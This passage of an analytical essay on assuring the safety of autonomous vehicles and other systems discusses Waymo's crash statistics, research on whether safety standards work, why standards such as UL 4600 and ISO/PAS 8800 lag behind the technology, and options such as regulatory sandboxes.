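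Researchers can avoid this all-or-nothing choice by asking how much the miles add to the confidence engineers already had. One participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, recommended this because nobody would put a car on the road without first taking many precautions.

As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a new car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. It then drives 50 million miles without a death. A good car has a 78% chance of doing this, and a bad one 8%.

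| Confidence that the car is good, before driving | After 50 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same miles support a much stronger safety claim if the company starts with good engineering evidence. By RAND's method alone, those miles would show only that the rate is below 6 deaths per 100 million miles. But the starting figure is a judgement about the quality of the engineering, so an overconfident company could choose a high one.

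### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's taxis have now driven far enough for a useful comparison of injuries. By June 2026, they had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average local drivers would have had over the same distance. The table gives approximate numbers.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
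|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The human figures come from police reports and local traffic data. Waymo adjusts them because its taxis spend more time in the busier parts of each city, where crashes are more common. Waymo's peer-reviewed 2025 study used the same general method on 56.7 million miles and found similar reductions, including 92% for pedestrians (Waymo). Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who analysed Waymo's data on nearly 100 million miles, found 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025).

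These results have several limits. Three serious crashes is a small number, so by the usual statistical method the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The comparison excludes motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the taxis use only roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day with the available traffic data.

The figure for all injuries depends partly on an estimate that 32% of injury crashes between human drivers go unreported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbags do not use this correction.

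The choice of comparison driver matters more. Waymo's benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, whereas British law and the UN regulations refer to a careful and competent driver. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average ones, the reduction would be 64%, or about 47% without the correction for unreported crashes. The result therefore looks robust for injuries, although nobody knows the true figure for careful drivers.

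The fact that Waymo's cars are newer explains little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims across 25 million miles of driving, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Waymo says on its safety page that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its total mileage is very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and the page does not give a separate count of fatal crashes. The American average death rate also covers motorways and rural roads, so it would be the wrong benchmark for city taxis.

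### Whether this answers the working group

Waymo's record weakens the working group's rejection of mileage evidence in one respect. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, which by the group's reasoning should make them worthless as evidence about the current version. Yet the reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million miles (Waymo), at 220 million (Waymo (2026)) and at 271 million.

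For the cumulative reduction to stay at 82%, the reduction over the latest 50 million miles or so must have been roughly between 80% and 85%, which leaves little room for a recent change. This suggests that Waymo's methods for developing and releasing software have produced consistently good results. These results are also reasonable evidence about the next version, provided the company does not change its methods or operating area very much. A single bad update could still cause harm before it showed up in the statistics.

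The group's other points are stronger. The miles were driven after deployment, so they could not have justified the first driverless trip. They do not settle the question of deaths, and another manufacturer cannot rely on them even if it uses similar sensors.

Waymo's results also do not show that guidance works. The company assesses each release under its own safety framework, writes a safety case, and treats the crash data as a check on both. But its skilled engineers, plentiful money and detailed maps could also explain the results. To isolate the effect of the safety case, researchers would need data from comparable companies that assured safety differently.

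### Research on whether standards work

Researchers had the same difficulty with conventional software. In May 2014 two NASA researchers held a workshop on how to test safety standards, which Graydon and Holloway (2015) recorded in full. In a shorter paper, *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway wrote that there was little compelling evidence of the overall efficacy of such standards, and no widely agreed definition of what it means for one to "work". They described four possibilities, which the port firm's detector can illustrate:

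- **Less uncertainty:** people who follow the standard have better grounds for believing that the detector is safe.
- **Fewer known mistakes:** developers are less likely to forget about dusk.
- **More competent developers:** engineers learn from the standard, or firms without the necessary skills give up.
- **More power for assessors:** an assessor can refuse approval until the firm improves the detector.

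A standard might succeed in one of these ways and fail in another. A vaguely worded objective, for example, may give assessors more power without reducing uncertainty.

Supporters of standards usually point to aviation's good record with software. Graydon and Holloway found this kind of argument unconvincing, because careful developers may both follow the standard and build safe software. Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without standards.

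Counting failures doesn't help much either, because safety-critical software should be so good that nobody expects to see it fail, as Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) pointed out in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. They proposed to test the theory that following a standard gives some confidence that software has no faults, and that this confidence supports a cautious prediction about the software's future operation. The theory fits an emergency stop much better than a pedestrian detector, which everyone expects to make some errors.

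Researchers can instead test a condition that must hold if a standard works. At the workshop, McDermid suggested checking whether software developed to a higher integrity level has fewer dangerous faults. If it does not, the extra work is hard to justify. Another condition is that assessors agree about who has complied. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, held that assessors should be able to determine compliance objectively. If two assessors disagree about whether the same test environment is "appropriate", researchers cannot reliably tell which systems comply, so they cannot compare the accident rates of compliant and non-compliant systems.

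Small controlled experiments are possible. Researchers could give reviewers the port firm's safety case, with its shortage of dusk recordings, and let half of them use the British objectives. If 40% of reviewers noticed the shortage without the objectives and 70% noticed it with them, the researchers would need about 84 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Students are easier to recruit than experienced assessors but may behave differently, and the result would apply only to that kind of fault. It would still be better evidence than the working group's published comparisons of topics.

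McDermid and Rae (2014), in *How did systems get so safe without adequate analysis methods?*, observe that fatal accident rates have fallen for decades in many industries, although engineers still use analysis techniques designed for much simpler systems and often apply them badly. These techniques may therefore deserve less credit for the improvement than people assume, which is an awkward possibility for anyone who writes guidance.

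Other plausible explanations include better materials, backup systems, experienced staff and the lessons of earlier accidents. Developers of autonomous systems can copy the backup systems straight away, but they have far fewer past accidents to learn from, so they may not get the same results from equally weak analysis. This makes it more important to report accidents and near misses, whatever one thinks of safety cases.

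### Where each kind of evidence is needed

The case for judging systems by outcomes is that the aim is to prevent injuries. A safety case can be well organised but wrong, as the Nimrod's was, and it can miss a hazard that soon appears in traffic. If Waymo's comparison is roughly right, its taxis have been involved in about 840 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have been. A regulator that ignored such a record because of a gap in the paperwork could leave people exposed to more dangerous human driving.

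Evidence about process is available before anyone gets hurt. It can also explain why a system is safe, which engineers need to know when they change it. It covers failures that an average would hide. Dragging one pedestrian barely alters the statistics of a large fleet, but the faulty manoeuvre behind it could injure someone else. Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, argues in a 2025 message on *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that concentrated risks also matter, for instance when a new technology transfers risk from one group to another. Waymo's figures show reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but they do not separate children or wheelchair users from other pedestrians.

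For a large taxi fleet, a regulator should therefore want process evidence before the first driverless trip and before each major update. Once the fleet has driven tens of millions of miles, its injury record should count for more than the quality of its documents. A poor record should override even an excellent safety case, but a company with a good record should still have to investigate a serious crash and justify a move to snowy roads.

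The port firm will never have that much data. If its ten trucks drove nonstop at 20 km/h, they would take about 250 years to cover 275 million miles. The firm has to base its decision to start on the fence, the braking tests, the laser scanner and a sound argument about the detector. Once the trucks are running, it can use the scanner's record of missed workers as outcome evidence.

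## Why assurance norms arrive after the technology

The port firm has to argue from first principles mainly because the technology arrived before anyone had written accepted methods for assuring it. The table lists eight documents, each with a date by which the technology it covers was already in public use.

| Document | Work began | First published | Revision | Technology in public use | Delay in years |
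|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCSC-153, the British objectives | 2017 | January 2019 | 2020, 2022, 2024 | Partly automated cars, by May 2016 | 2.7 |
| UL 4600 | April 2018 | April 2020 | 2022, 2023 | Driverless taxis open to all, October 2020 | Half a year early |
| ISO 21448 | Before 2019 | January 2019, as a PAS | Full standard in 2022, new draft in 2026 | Automatic emergency braking, 2003 | About 15 |
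| MISRA's argument context | 2019 | April 2024 | None | Driverless taxis, October 2020 | 3.5 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Before 2023 | December 2024 | Due since February 2026 | Partly automated cars, by May 2016 | 8.6 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Replaced a 2020 report | April 2025 | Registered December 2025 | Driverless taxis, October 2020 | 4.5 |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | 2018 | May 2026 | Compulsory version planned for 2030 | Small uncrewed boats, by 2017 | At least 8 |
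| ARP6983 / ED-324 for aircraft | 2019 | Target 31 December 2026 | Second issue planned | Cockpit systems still on demonstration in September 2026 | None yet |

These delays depend heavily on the starting date. UL 4600 looks early because its delay in the table is measured from the month Waymo opened its driverless taxis in Phoenix to the general public. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, had already sent a passenger alone through Austin in October 2015, four and a half years before UL 4600. The standard also came two years after the death in Tempe, which matters because a test car endangers pedestrians as much as a taxi does. The figure for ships is probably too high, because the IMO code is mainly for large cargo ships and the earliest uncrewed vessels were small.

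Aviation is the clearest exception. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that developers were still demonstrating AI systems for the cockpit in Cologne that September, while the European regulator moved towards requirements for particular uses. Airlines cannot carry passengers in an aircraft until an authority has approved its design, so the technology has to wait for a standard. Arizona had no comparable process for Uber's test cars, so Uber could test them without one. Some of the delay in setting norms for road vehicles therefore arose because the law allowed the technology by default, and a faster standards committee would not have removed it. The aviation approach has a drawback, since pilots have to wait for a runway detector that might prevent accidents.

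### Operating experience

One explanation for the delay is that good practice has to come from experience. The scope of ISO 21448 supports this. ISO (2022) does not intend the standard for airbags or stability control, because engineers already have well-trusted ways to design and test them. Those methods came from decades of use.

UL 4600 was published before any driverless taxi service was open to everyone. Its panel could write it that early because, as Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "We're not standardizing the product." A committee without much experience can require developers to justify their test data, but it needs experience to decide that 3,000 recordings at dusk are enough. Lack of experience therefore explains why standards omit numerical thresholds better than it explains why they arrive late.

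### Consensus and volunteer time

Formal agreement is not always slow. ULSE's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) reports that UL 4600, which went through a vote, took two years from the first discussions, with a draft ready by March 2019. The British working group, which had no voting rules, took about as long.

The larger bodies have been much slower. ISO took another 41 months to turn its provisional document on intended functionality into a full standard. The joint aviation committee planned to release its first report within six months, but EUROCAE dates that report to the end of 2020, at least a year after the committee formed. The first ballot on the committee's standard drew about 1,800 comments, which would take 450 hours, or more than 11 full working weeks, to discuss at 15 minutes each. SAE International and EUROCAE planned a second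 ballot for March 2026, and the standard was still a draft late that year.

The need for consensus is thus a good explanation for the slowest documents, but not for every document. UL 4600 had one lead technical contributor, so its panel may have had fewer competing texts to reconcile.

Most of these experts also have other jobs. The British group relied on volunteers, and Alexander made each member responsible for getting an employer's support where necessary. This probably contributed to the gaps between editions, which grew from one year to two. Company-backed work can also be slow. IEEE 2846 has eight companies as voting members, but its amendment came four years after the standard.

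### Private failure data

If companies shared their failures, committees could learn from all of them. The table cannot be used to test this explanation, because no industry in it had both many learned components in service and open failure records. Aviation has long investigated accidents, but it uses few learned components.

Developers have at least a clear motive for secrecy. *Review of Legislation Governing Autonomous Systems* (2026), published by the Society of Maritime Industries, a British trade association, describes operational data as an advantage that developers in Norway and the United States are building up over their British rivals. A company that sees its data this way has little reason to share it with a standards committee. The Cruise case showed that a company may be reluctant to volunteer damaging facts even to its regulator. Neither example shows that any particular standard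 would have appeared sooner with better data.

### Driving models trained end to end

The technology can also change while a committee is writing. Automated driving provides a good example because its basic design has shifted since 2017.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the older design, a chain of separate modules. Suppose a taxi approaches a pedestrian at dusk. A perception module draws a box around the pedestrian, a prediction module estimates where they will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns that path into steering and braking. If the taxi fails to brake, engineers can inspect each module's output and might find that the box was missing. They can then replace the perception module without changing the planner.

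In an end-to-end design, developers train the whole chain together to drive well. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, distinguish two versions:

- **Monolithic:** a single model turns sensor data directly into commands for the steering and brakes. It never has to report a pedestrian at all.
- **Modular end-to-end:** the modules and the connections between them remain, but training adjusts them all at once to reduce errors in the final driving.

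In early 2024, while ISO was still working on ISO/PAS 8800, Tesla began giving customers driver-assistance software that used an end-to-end neural network for city streets in place of a large amount of hand-written code. ISO published the document that December.

An end-to-end model makes the port firm's kind of test much less useful. Engineers can check a detector by comparing its output with the labels on recorded images, but an end-to-end model has no such output, so they have to judge its driving. If the model brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the recording cannot show what would have happened next, so the engineers need to test the model in a simulator, on a track or on a road.

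Keeping the modules solves only part of the problem. A safety case for the older design would rely on an error target for perception, but after joint training that target no longer reliably indicates how safely the taxi drives. For example, the perception module might learn to ignore people behind fences because they never affect the driving. Its miss rate could then double while the taxi becomes safer. It could also keep the same miss rate but start missing people in the road.

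### Which guidance covers these models

The main documents for road vehicles include end-to-end models in their scope, but they provide little specific help with them.

- **UL 4600** is technology neutral and covers the validation of any function based on machine learning (UL). However, a developer could not supply separate error rates for perception if the model had no perception output.
- **ISO 21448** deals with how the vehicle behaves. Its calculation of a test distance still works, because testers only have to count events such as false braking.
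- **ISO/PAS 8800** is not restricted to particular AI methods. But ISO says that it does not focus on the details of any specific one, and gives deep neural networks as an example. It has an annex on identifying software units within neural networks.
- **ISO/TS 5083** covers the whole vehicle and has an annex that applies the guidance on AI to automated driving.

The aviation draft has a much narrower scope. It would exclude models trained with reinforcement learning, and a report on what the draft lacks for such models is due in June 2027.

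Researchers have found the same lack of methods. Kou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that end-to-end driving had no dedicated safety framework, despite ISO/PAS 8800. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) adds that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to generate artificial rare scenarios but doesn't specify how to verify and measure what it requires. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), approving a vehicle module by module is likely to reach its limits as designs become more integrated. If developers build a driving model on another company's general-purpose model, that supplier will hold some of the necessary evidence. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* examines this division of work for language models.

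Kou and colleagues propose extending STPA, a hazard analysis method that the IMO code also cites. Engineers usually apply STPA to a system in operation and treat a driving model as a single unit, without analysing its parts. The extended method also covers the modules inside the model, as well as information gathering, data preparation, training and verification. In a study of a motorway driving function, the researchers identified hazards such as incomplete training scenes that bias the data. They selected the examples they published, so the study does not measure how many more hazards the extended method finds. The study also focuses on models that still have modules and leaves out those without, which are the hardest case.

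Another approach is to let the model propose an action and have a separate mechanism limit or reject it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that practical systems will need something like this, because most public evidence for end-to-end models still consists of benchmark results. The port firm's laser scanner would do this job equally well whether the truck used a separate detector or an end-to-end model.

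To deal with changing technology, ISO wrote in general terms and left out detail, while the aviation committee covered only a few well-understood techniques in its first edition. Neither approach necessarily delayed the document.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the wider pattern the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

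Some delay is normal, since lawmakers can hardly regulate something before it exists. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* therefore reserves the term "pacing problem" for an unreasonable lag. The delays before UL 4600 and the British objectives look fairly normal by that test. The nearly nine years before ISO/PAS 8800 are harder to justify, though there is no agreed threshold for an unreasonable lag.

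A stronger version of the theory, in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity* (Kaal, 2016), describes innovation as speeding up while government agencies take longer to make rules. The eight documents cannot confirm this, because the known starting dates all fall between 2017 and 2019. The second edition of ISO 26262 came seven years after the first, and the third will come at least eight years after the second. This is a small hint of slowing, but two intervals are very little evidence for a trend.

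*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) proposes measuring this lag with indicators such as how long reports take and how long institutions take to respond. For the Tempe crash, the response time was about two years if UL 4600 counts as the response, and more than eight if only the UN regulations count. The researchers acknowledge that direct evidence about robots run by general-purpose models is still limited, so their argument is mainly about the future.

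The slow pace of standard-setting is only part of the difficulty. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that traditional tools of government are poorly matched to the technical solutions that AI needs, and the history of these standards supports their argument. A committee could publish a standard sooner and still not know how many recordings at dusk are enough for safety assurance.

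### The case against early codification

Publishing assurance norms sooner has its own risks. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) recounts a dilemma that the social scientist David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it is entrenched and expensive to change.

A standard can become entrenched too. Once it names a method, companies buy tools for it, consultants train people in it and customers write it into contracts, so all of them have a reason to resist a better method. In *Governing Emerging Technology*, Thierer (2022) cites the "near-permanence of regulation" as one reason to prefer flexible, non-binding guidance.

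In *Baker v Quantum*, an ordinary employer could rely on the noise code's 1972 limit until the late 1980s. A maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors, if set too early, could protect companies in the same way long after better detectors became available.

Rules can also fit a new technology badly from the start. The Society of Maritime Industries complains that a recent British code required full workboat certification for small uncrewed vessels, including ones under 7 metres. Its members said this made some operations unviable and drove trials overseas. Officials later introduced an exemption, which the association considers too narrow at 4.5 metres. Its members would save money under lighter rules, but it is reasonable to ask why a boat with nobody aboard should meet requirements meant to protect a crew.

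Delay also gives engineers time to experiment. Since 2019, they have been able to try the British objectives, and later UL 4600, York's processes and Adelard's defeaters, without any authority choosing between them. The British group could easily become more cautious about neuron coverage because nobody had to use it.

This is a strong argument against fixing methods and numbers early, but a weaker one for waiting in general. Trying several methods helps only if somebody compares the results, and hardly anyone has. Meanwhile, people near the vehicles bear the risk. Much of what Uber lacked in Tempe, such as a safety manager and regular checks on operators, was old practice that was clearly worth requiring without years of experiment.

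### Objectives and provisional documents

Committees have tried several ways to publish sooner, most commonly stating objectives and leaving the methods to developers. This lets the committee avoid settling its hardest disagreements, but companies and assessors then have to settle the same questions for each product.

The Society of Maritime Industries reports that certifying authorities ask for different things because clear, practical guidance on software assurance is lacking. One member spent a six-figure sum on rework after an authority's expectations changed late in a project. A large shipbuilder could absorb this cost more easily than a small software firm.

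Provisional documents can be published sooner because they require less agreement. Engineers had ISO's guidance on intended functionality more than three years before the full standard, but the guidance had a narrower scope, and they then had to check their work against its replacement. Even documents produced under a lighter procedure can be late. Simkin (2021) gave spring 2023 as the expected date for ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, but the published report is dated 2024.

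A provisional document also needs a successor. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision 14 months after publication, and lists two preliminary replacement projects as abandoned. The abandonment may only reflect a change of plan, since work on a series of full standards is now under way.

### Yearly revision

A committee that revises its text often can publish an imperfect version and correct it later, but neither the British group nor UL's panel kept to its planned schedule for long.

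Even if volunteers could keep up with a yearly schedule, users might not want one. A company that takes four years to develop a vehicle would see four editions in that time, and would have to choose between working to an old text and repeatedly reopening its safety case. The British group reduces this problem by keeping the numbers of deleted objectives, but an assessor still has to know which edition applies.

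### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets companies test a product under supervision, usually in a limited area and with some of the normal rules relaxed. This addresses the lack of operating experience. If the port firm could run two trucks in a fenced part of the yard for six months of winter, it would learn far more about operating at dusk than it could from 60 recordings.

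Britain has been developing a sandbox for autonomous vessels through its Maritime Regulatory Innovation Framework. In March 2026 it was not yet fully operational, according to the Society of Maritime Industries. Developers were still negotiating individual arrangements with the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, and some reported delays of three to six months before a trial. The society also considers the agency short of expertise in autonomy and software. It therefore wants permanent funding for the sandbox and more specialists at the agency.

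People who share the water with a test vessel lose some of the protection of the ordinary rules. The results also apply only to the conditions of the trial, so a boat's good performance in a sheltered harbour is little evidence of how it would perform on the open sea. If the company keeps the results to itself, the regulator gains experience but other developers do not, so a sandbox contributes most to shared good practice when companies must agree to publish their results before they can take part.

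### Open publication

The British group's main results are free to use and adapt, but ISO sells its documents, and the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800 costs 227 Swiss francs. That is little for a car manufacturer, but it might matter to a student, a cycling charity or a small supplier that needs a dozen standards.

The licence is a greater obstacle to quick improvement. Under the terms printed in ISO/TS 5083, a single-user licence holder cannot share the text even with a colleague, and nobody may put it into an AI tool without special permission (ISO). An engineer who finds a weakness in the document therefore cannot simply circulate a corrected version.

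Publishing openly means giving up the sales income that helps pay for the committees' administration, as well as control over the text. Two companies could adapt the same free objectives differently and both claim to follow them.

Voluntary guidance also has no enforcement of its own. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* reports on a study that assessed soft law programmes against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. The more effective ones had credible indirect enforcement, and people regarded them as legitimate. For the British objectives, that enforcement could come from an insurer that asks to see them before covering the port firm's trucks, or from HSE if it recognises them.
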